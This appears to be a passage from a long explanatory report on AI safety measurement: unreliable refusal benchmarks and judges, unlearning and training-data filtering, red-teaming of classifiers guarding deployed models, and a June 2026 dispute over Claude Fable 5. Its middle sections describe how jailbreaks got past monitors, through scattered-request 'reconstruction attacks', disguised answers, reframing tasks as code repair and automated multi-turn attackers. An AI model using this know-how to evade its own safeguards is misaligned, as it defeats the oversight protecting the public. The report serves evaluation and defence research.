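Refusal rate is easy to measure, but developers care about whether a user ends up with something dangerous. Chen and colleagues did not run the code the models produced. They used GPT-4 to label the answers and checked 269 of the labels by hand. Of the 195 answers in this sample labelled harmful, 27 were garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. The refusal rate was less affected, as GPT-4 labelled 65 answers in the sample as refusals and the researchers counted 60.

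Automated judges can do much worse than that. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful, all from four open models. By the paper's counts, the human labellers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other automated judges, tested on a balanced selection, did only slightly better than chance on average. Many of the answers came from attacks that garble the text or make thousands of attempts, so an ordinary corrected program would probably be easier to judge. The human labels record whether the model tried to comply, not whether it succeeded, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful.

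Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors distort comparisons. Let α be the true share of requests that get a harmful answer. Suppose a judge catches a fraction TPR of the harmful answers (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless ones (the false positive rate). On average, the judge will report a harmful share of

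TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If TPR or FPR differs between two conditions, the reported shares can differ even when the true ones are equal. This risk is greater when comparing tasks, because the answer to a repair or completion request often repeats the user's own material. In an invented example, 5% of answers are truly harmful for both questions and repairs, and the judge catches 90% of them in each case. It wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers to questions but 20% of harmless repairs, because it counts the user's malicious code as the model's work. It would report 6.4% for questions and 23.5% for repairs. A researcher who didn't measure the judge's errors separately for each task would conclude that repair requests produced harmful answers almost four times as often.

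The number of attempts has to match as well. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one method 392 attempts per request and judged the other on a single answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. They also sent unmodified harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests, not far below the 88% an earlier study reported for its best jailbreak. A coding agent that works through many steps and retries its failures also gets more chances than a model that answers one question.

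Some test items aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts from a well-known study that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The original study counts answering either of the last two as a failure, even though a model that does so has done nothing wrong.

Other items are harmful but easy to find elsewhere. RMCBench's malicious code came from GitHub projects with at least 200 stars, so anyone could have downloaded it. Developers may also have used public test items in training. A model might then refuse the familiar wording of a request more reliably than a new request of the same kind, which would exaggerate the effect of any reformulation.

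Refusal rates can also be too low. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the model's reasoning or its final answer contained harmful content. A response in which the model worked through a dangerous idea and then declined to share it would be counted as unsafe, even if the user never saw the reasoning.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies separates the effect of the type of task from the effects of disguise, false context and differences in what the user already has. RMCBench varied the task but used different items for each one. Zhou and colleagues matched their items closely and verified the intent, but varied only wording and language. The Purdue team removed the stated purpose, which changed the information the model had about the user's aim.

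*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026) compared requests made in direct chat with the same requests presented as code repair. Newer models gave unsafe answers in 8 of 816 trials both in chat and as single-step code fixes, but were less reliable when the requests formed part of longer programming work. At rates this low, 816 trials per condition can't exclude a difference of nearly one percentage point, which would double the risk. Still, these two conditions show no sign of a gap like RMCBench's.

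Researchers could isolate the effect of the task using the 1,024-function program from the previous section. They would give every model the same file and ask either where the flaw is or for a corrected copy, wording each request in several plain ways with no cover story. Each answer would be scored by whether it let the user locate the flaw, so a repair that changed the wrong function wouldn't count as a leak. The researchers would also need files with harmless flaws. If a model refused to locate a dangerous flaw but repaired it, and treated both requests alike for the harmless files, the change of task would be the most likely explanation.

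## Tests of whether removed knowledge can still be recovered

A refusal test measures whether a model will help. That matters less if the developer has removed the knowledge, because the model may attempt a harmful repair and fail. But a failed answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Suppose the museum's guide can't say who burned the letters. The knowledge may be absent because the guide never read the last chapter. It may be present but unexpressed because the guide read the chapter and then learned to reply "I don't know". In that case, a visitor might still get it by asking for a corrected summary. Or it may be derivable, if the guide never read the chapter but can work out the culprit from the soot in a visitor's summary.

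Testers can expose unexpressed knowledge by asking for the same fact in several forms or by training the model a little further, since training usually restores a suppressed fact much faster than it teaches a new one. A test for derivable knowledge has to include the kind of material a user would supply.

### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods continue a model's training with the goal partly reversed. In ordinary training, the weights shift so that the model gives a higher probability p(a | q) to the right answer a after a question q. To make the model forget, the developer collects a forget set of questions whose answers should go and a retain set whose answers should stay, and adjusts the weights to minimise

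average of log p(a | q) over the forget set + λ × average of −log p(a | q) over the retain set.

The first part falls as the right answers in the forget set become less likely. The second part, weighted by λ, rises if the model starts to lose answers it should keep. Researchers call this method gradient difference, or gradient ascent when it lacks the second part. In rejection tuning, a simpler method, the developer trains the model to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about the target.

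These methods change how the model responds to the examples in the forget set, but the formula doesn't refer to the fact itself. If the examples all ask who wrote a certain novel, the model may learn to give the author's name a low probability after each of those questions. The name could still be the most likely word when the model fills a gap in a sentence or corrects a paragraph. A developer who tests only with questions of the same kind would conclude that the unlearning worked.

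### The same knowledge in another format

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tried to make two small open models forget famous people, one person at a time. They then tested the models with questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts. The table gives some of their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people. Each score is roughly the percentage of the correct answer's wording that appeared in the model's reply.

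| Unlearning method | Blanks about the person | Questions about the person | Questions about related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 73.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation, a modified gradient ascent | 33.4 | 21.0 | 69.9 |
| Rejection tuning | 72.7 | 13.4 | 45.6 |

After rejection tuning, the model answered few questions about the person but still filled most of the blanks. It also lost nearly half its score on questions about related subjects, which it was supposed to remain able to answer. The training had mostly taught it to decline a kind of question. With the other two methods, the scores for answering questions and filling blanks both fell a long way, so the size of the gap between them depends heavily on the unlearning method.

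The blanks came from Wikipedia sentences that the model had probably seen word for word, so filling them in may be easier than answering questions. Counting shared words is also a crude way to score answers. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) still reports these scores for comparison with older work but relies mainly on judges' assessments.

Questions can sometimes reveal knowledge that completion tests miss. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, using text with generic words in place of the books' special terms. When those researchers tested the model by having it continue passages about Harry Potter, its "familiarity" score was 77% lower than the original model's. Yet it answered short trivia questions about the books at least as well as the original.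 Because completion isn't always the weak point, a developer can't make a model safe by finding one leaky format and adding it to the tests.

Lynch and colleagues also trained the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, and its familiarity score returned almost to its original level. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model learns about Harry Potter from those sentences.

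### Matched tests from 2025 and 2026

RWKU's blanks and questions weren't matched pairs, so some of the gap between them could come from differences in the facts they covered. Newer tests use the same facts for every question format. *Cascade* (2026), for example, describes a protocol that tests each of 400 facts about invented authors in five ways, one of which supplies partial cues.

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested unlearning on claims from scientific papers. They generated eight questions per claim in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank, and judging whether one statement explains another. They divided the questions that passed their checks into two sets covering the same claims, and used one set for unlearning. With gradient difference, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on computer-science claims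 fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the set used for unlearning, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other set. Both sets contained all four formats, so the forgetting did not carry over even to new questions in the same formats.

On the true-or-false test, a model that had forgotten the claims and was guessing would get about half of the 101 statements in each set wrong. The tested model got 68 wrong in the set used for unlearning and none in the other. It had apparently learned to give wrong answers to particular statements, or to favour one of the two possible answers, rather than forgotten the claims.

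Some runs with Llama 3 did produce forgetting on both sets. On medical claims, one method cut accuracy from 71.9% to 26.7% on the set used for unlearning and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the other. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%, a loss that a developer who wanted a capable model would be unlikely to accept.

Indirect questions can also recover knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. For five unlearning methods, most of the tested models produced more of the supposedly erased knowledge when answering the multi-hop questions. Multi-hop questions are closer to repair than reworded questions are, because a repair uses knowledge as a step toward another result.

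However, a model that answers a new version of a question correctly may have guessed or reasoned its way there without any hidden knowledge. The fairest comparison is with a model retrained without the material. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison for models that handle both images and text. The researchers counted questions that a model got wrong in their original form but right every time the answer options were reordered. In one setting this happened for 13% of questions with the unlearned models and 26% with the retrained one. In another the figures were 23% and 17%. The researchers found no sign of hidden knowledge in their main experiments, although one group of models trained on shuffled options showed a large gap (25% against 6%). Reordering options is a much smaller change than turning a question into a repair, so these results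 don't contradict the others, but they suggest that studies without a retrained model may overstate how much knowledge survives.

A researcher can score a multiple-choice test by whether the model assigns the highest probability to the correct answer's letter or to its full text. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), further training seemed to restore unlearned knowledge under the first scoring rule but less so under the second. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple choice can also miss damage to a model's general abilities that appears when the model has to write its own answers.

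The best evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in place comes from work on the models' internals. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. They altered an unlearned model's internal activity, without changing its weights, and raised its score to 64.7%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. An ordinary user of a chat service can't do this, but the result means that the knowledge was still in the model, unexpressed, and a user might reach it by some other route.

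### Keeping a subject out of the training text

If a model never learns something, it has nothing to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology. Their stronger filter removed every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, a weaker version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

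On WMDP-Bio, which has four options per question, choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, and scored each answer by the probability the model gave it. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects from filtering.

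O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. They acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000, and expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The reason for the resistance matters for task reformulation. The models behaved as though they had to learn the subject, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent.

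How much knowledge a filter removes depends on its precision. In an experiment by Anthropic, filtering lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin above chance, with no significant drop in coding or general knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports much stronger results from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. In the largest models tested, token filtering set back learning of the removed subject as much as cutting computation more than 7,000-fold would have, while document filtering was equivalent to a cut of about 30-fold. Token filtering also slightly reduced ability in neighbouring areas of biology.

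Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering removes a subject for everyone, including vaccine researchers, so a developer who wanted to serve them would have to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) avoid the second model by adding a small module to each layer of the network for each restricted subject. For example, virology documents always update the virology modules during training but only sometimes update the shared part of the network. The developer can later switch those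 modules off for most users and leave them on for those with a legitimate need.

Roland and colleagues measured how much a model had lost on a subject by finding the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on that subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means no loss. In a trial with children's stories sorted by theme, the modular model scored 0.95 on themes it was meant to keep and 0.77 on those it was meant to lose. Brief retraining raised the score on the lost themes to 0.86. Filtering gave almost the same results (0.96, 0.78 and 0.87). A conventional unlearning method reduced the score on the themes to be lost only to 0.84, and retraining restored it to 0.98.

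Much of the skill of predicting a story is general knowledge of language, so the ratio can be as high as 0.77 even for a theme the model was supposed to lose. In experiments with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, the gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The modular model also removed subjects more effectively than filtering when labels were imperfect. When half the training data had no label, its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering, because a filter lets through unlabelled documents on those subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had earlier found a similar tolerance for labelling errors in a related method, tested on Wikipedia's biology articles.

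Neither approach has a track record in a leading commercial model. Roland and colleagues measured text prediction in models not yet trained to follow instructions, and say they don't know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

### When the user supplies the missing material

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the filtered models with the missing information in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, which showed that they could still use the facts they lacked when given them.

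Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. No defence they tested withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking probably also hinders honest users, since a model that can't use a passage about pathogens can't explain it to a vaccine researcher.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the relevant text could often just read it, so the model adds little. That is less true of code. In the 1,024-function program, the user already has the flawed function but can't recognise it. A model trained without any writing about security might be unable to give the flaw's specialist name, but it could still detect that the function accepts more data than it has room for, because that is an ordinary programming mistake. In a comparison task, the user supplies both the flawed and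 corrected versions, so the model needs to recall even less.

Removal should therefore protect best against completion tasks where the missing piece has to come from the model's memory, like the torn page missing the culprit's name, and least against tasks that general skill is enough to finish. The open-book test supports only part of this prediction, because it shows only that filtered models can pick out an answer from a passage that contains it. Finding a flaw in a program takes several steps of reasoning, and a model with no knowledge of security might do that less well.

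### Separating cybersecurity from programming

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents. They think it works less well on tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Skill at finding flaws in code depends partly on facts, such as the details of published vulnerabilities, which a filter could remove. Much of the rest is the ability to see that a program will do something its author didn't intend, which a model can learn from ordinary code and bug reports. (Whether a developer could remove that ability without harming defenders came up in the dispute over Fable 5.) Biology differs in degree, since troubleshooting an experiment also takes general reasoning.

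*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the two can be separated. It describes further training that greatly reduced a model's performance on questions about offensive cybersecurity, with minimal effect on general computing questions or MMLU. But answering questions about attacks is different from writing or repairing code, and the results described earlier give good reason to test coding separately.

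Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module has a similar limitation. It learned from research papers on security, networking and operating systems, while ordinary code went into the shared part of the network. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting the text of such papers, but that is weak evidence about whether the model could still find a flaw in a program. The researchers warn that clean separation may be impossible by any method when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially.

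The only evidence from a leading commercial model is indirect. In April 2026 Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Its cyber ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, according to the blogger thezvi's summary of the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. This is the result a developer would want, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much the experiment contributed. The next model, Opus 4.8, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations when it ran without safeguards, but the two performed about equally with safeguards on.

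## Red-teaming of the classifiers that guard deployed models

Developers have not yet shown that they can remove a skill like exploit development from a leading commercial model, so they rely heavily on the classifiers around it. They test these classifiers by red-teaming, which is inviting or paying people to defeat a safeguard in order to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Unlike a fixed test of refusals, red-teaming lets people choose their own approach and keep trying until something works.

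### Training classifiers from written rules

Sharma and colleagues named their Constitutional Classifiers after the constitution, their list of permitted and restricted topics. A model that had not been trained to refuse wrote the requests and answers used to train the classifiers, and another model removed any refusals that still appeared. The researchers expanded the data by translating and paraphrasing the examples, adding known jailbreaks, and using a model to generate further attacks. They also added harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers would learn to recognize ordinary use. A developer can restrict something new by editing the constitution and generating the data again.

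These changes alter a request's wording, language or disguise but keep its content. The published list doesn't include turning a question into a repair or a completion, although the researchers withheld some details for security. If the data has no such examples, the classifiers could have the same gap that Wei and colleagues suspected in refusal training. But a classifier that has learned to recognise restricted content in an answer may not need examples of the task.

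For the first large test, the team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The researchers traced one apparent success to a fault in their own system, which had kept sending text after the classifier flagged the answer.

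The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. The researchers built a more tolerant version but tested it only with automated methods. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone.

### Reading the answer together with the request

In this design the output classifier did not receive the request, so it would have allowed an answer like the museum guide's "The longer one is accurate". The input classifier was meant to prevent this by blocking requests for coded answers.

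In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Hoagy Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that attackers had sometimes got past both classifiers. Some used "reconstruction attacks", which disguise a request by scattering its pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model disguise its answer.

The team replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier and, in its tests, dropped the output classifier. The exchange classifier first reads the request alone and can block it. If it doesn't, the model begins to answer, and the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the request and everything written so far. It stops the answer as soon as the combination looks harmful. A code is easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the agreement to use it, and pieces scattered through a request often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them.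 The researchers needed no special training for this because they could let an ordinary input classifier keep reading as the model answered.

### Screening in two stages

Reading every answer this way took 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier in front. It reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm from the first classifier wastes a little computation but doesn't block anybody, so the developer can make that classifier very sensitive.

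In the team's first version, the smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about a tenth of the traffic on to it. Together they used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic.

The final version uses a probe for the initial screening, as Fable 5.1 does. The probe costs almost nothing because it reuses calculations that the model makes anyway, and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines both verdicts:

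final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A higher score means harm is more likely. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Training the probe raised a problem that also matters for completion and repair, where much of an answer may be the user's own harmless text. Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer often opens harmlessly. If two answers share an opening and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate all the way through the opening. The researchers instead gave each position t in the answer a weight of

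exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the probe's score at that position, averaged over the last few tokens, the sum covers all positions s, and τ is a constant they set to 1. A position scored 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one scored −4. The probe can treat the opening as harmless without penalty and react when the harm appears. This ought to help with a long corrected program that contains one dangerous change, though the team tested it only on exchanges about weapons.

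### How the designs compared

Red-teamers again looked for one method that would get the model to answer a set of weapons questions, and this time the set had eight. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if the model answered more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The table shows compute relative to the old pair of classifiers, which is set at 100.

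| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

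The exchange classifier had less than half the old design's rate of vulnerabilities, but that comparison rests on only 15 vulnerabilities in total. If both designs were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a result that favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This is better evidence but still rough, because the designs guarded different Claude models and the team changed half the questions and the payment scheme partway through.

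Successful attacks also took longer against the exchange classifier. Four methods got a model with the old classifiers to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. One method did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. The team also ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The researchers compared this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new structure.

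Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the version with two exchange classifiers in stages, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak may therefore reflect who took part as much as how well the safeguard works. The researchers don't report whether the same experts tried the final design.

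### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Getting past a classifier can make a model's answers worse. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science in the form that two of the attacks required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model kept about 15% of its margin over guessing under the first attack and about half under the second.

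Both attacks forced the model to piece together a scattered request and disguise its answer, and that extra work probably explains much of the loss in accuracy. An ordinary repair request requires neither, because the user's program and the model's corrected version are both in plain text. The model has practised this task extensively in training, so there is no obvious reason for its accuracy to fall.

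A repair request, by contrast, hides nothing from an exchange classifier, which can read the faulty program, the corrected one and the difference between them. Whether the classifier blocks the answer depends on its accuracy and on whether its rules count that difference as harmful. A rule that counted it as harmful would also block every maintainer who submitted the same file.

Developers can't count on a jailbreak to make a model's answers worse, because even an elaborate one may barely reduce the model's performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the best universal jailbreak that the company's automated search had found. It was tried on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

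### Tests of OpenAI's cyber safeguards

Sharma and colleagues tested only questions about weapons. Cybersecurity is probably harder for classifiers to guard, because so much of it can be used for both attack and defense. Much of the outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, reported that the institute's red-teamers had jailbroken every model they had tried. One model took them about ten minutes, while another, released six months later, took over seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the difference in expert effort as 40-fold. For a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes such differences to developers'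 investment in particular safeguards. In a public competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. If repair requests expose a gap in a model's safeguards, its developer shouldn't expect a more intelligent model to close it without further work.

OpenAI's cyber monitor also has two stages. A fast classifier decides whether an exchange concerns cybersecurity, and a reasoning model assigns the response to a threat category and blocks the high-risk ones. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version it received was misconfigured. According to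 OpenAI, the final set-up blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testers.

GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before its launch, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development, apparently without loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

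These times probably understate how long a criminal would need. UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could immediately see the classifiers' verdicts. For the institute's earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI had also provided model variants with some guardrails removed, and had switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others. An outsider would have none of this help, but would also have no deadline.

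OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours automatically searching for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the model initially completed 10% of CyberGym tasks using the best jailbreak, and none after further changes. That result covers one known attack, and UK AISI's experience suggests that fixing known attacks leaves others to find.

On a deliberately difficult set of high-risk examples, the monitor caught 94.8% of those in biology and 80.6% of those in cybersecurity. The cyber examples may have been harder, but because the monitor missed about a fifth of them, much still depends on the model's own refusals and the checks on accounts.

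Those refusals have since improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests leave out the production classifiers, so they measure the model's own refusals. The comparison may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacking models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model not used in Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

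### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cyber safeguards on the Constitutional Classifiers. It trained them on harmful exchanges about cybersecurity, added variations that imitated the jailbreaks it feared most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks, reasoning that these make large-scale abuse possible.

The most commonly cited figure for these safeguards, about 1,000 hours of bounty testing, comes from a public contest in which Anthropic had participants attack Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. According to the Fable 5 system card, Opus 4.8 was behind very similar safeguards, and participants found two task-specific jailbreaks but no universal one in about 100,000 attempts. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants couldn't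 automate their attacks through its API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

An automated red-teamer had more freedom. It could take up to 400 turns, break a task into smaller parts and backtrack when blocked. Anthropic built it from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 with no training to refuse. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that somewhat weaker models could usually do, so a failure most likely meant that the safeguards had worked. The low figure for Fable 5 is good evidence that its safeguards stop this attacker, but a patient expert would be harder to stop.

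Experts at UK AISI got further. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to complete one. They were still working on the attack when Anthropic launched the model. The institute warned that it hadn't put comparable time and effort into testing Fable 5 and other safeguards, so a comparison with the six hours for GPT-5.5 doesn't show which company's safeguards were stronger.

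Several security firms tested the safeguards too, mostly on Opus 4.8:

- Trajectory Labs found one way to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, which took five days to adapt to the launch version.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together, and not just to risky words.
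- ALICE couldn't get any of the set tasks completed, but found that the safeguards blocked marginal dual-use requests inconsistently.

In February 2026 UK AISI had announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five more days trying to apply it and found no universal jailbreak, though it did obtain some individual answers. Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. After the launch, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks.

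These results don't apply exactly to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic now allows searching source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block.

### Whether the tests covered ordinary tasks

Nearly all the assigned tasks in these tests were openly harmful. Sharma and colleagues used weapons questions, and OpenAI gave UK AISI a list of malicious cyber requests. Anthropic's tasks for Fable 5 covered exploiting vulnerabilities, developing ransomware and worms, and taking over a target system. None of the developers describes a set of harmless-looking repair, completion or comparison tasks.

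Red-teamers were free to present an attack as a repair, and some may have done so. Anthropic says that both successful jailbreaks in the public contest were on simpler, more dual-use tasks and needed "question-specific reframing" or supporting software. That could describe either a change of task or a cover story. But a red-teamer succeeded only by getting the offensive task done, and would have scored nothing for submitting the program with 1,024 functions, receiving a corrected copy and learning which function was flawed.

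This scoring suits a developer that wants to prevent complete attacks, and Linder and colleagues would also rate the location of a flaw as a small contribution to such an attack. But the low success rates under it are weak evidence of how often an ordinary repair reveals restricted information.

One of Anthropic's capability tests is closer to a comparison task. In ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs web programs in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build an exploit. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, and the model had often done a good deal of work by then. Because the task openly called for an exploit, we can't tell from this result whether the classifiers would have reacted if a user had only asked what the patch changed and why it mattered.

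Developers may not want the classifiers to react to repair requests. The policy for GPT-5.6 lets people use the model to debug code and look for vulnerabilities in it. While preparing GPT-5.5, OpenAI consulted outside security advisers, who wanted authorised defenders to keep access to patch validation (checking that a fix works). Under rules like these, a repair that reveals a flaw is an intended result, not a jailbreak. Fable 5.1 goes further towards removing the discrepancy between asking for a flaw and asking for a repair. Someone with the source code can ask it directly where the flaw is, so they gain nothing by asking for a corrected copy instead.

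That leaves the marginal dual-use work, which ALICE found was blocked inconsistently. The technique behind the June 2026 dispute fell in this area. Anthropic described the work it unlocked as routine and defensive, but still trained a new classifier to block it.

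## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 and a request to fix code

The best-known real case of task reformulation began with a request to fix code. It led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for nearly three weeks, and the people who debated it never agreed on whether the safeguards had failed.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

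That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

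At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Accounts of that day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company said the government cited a national security threat and gave no details.

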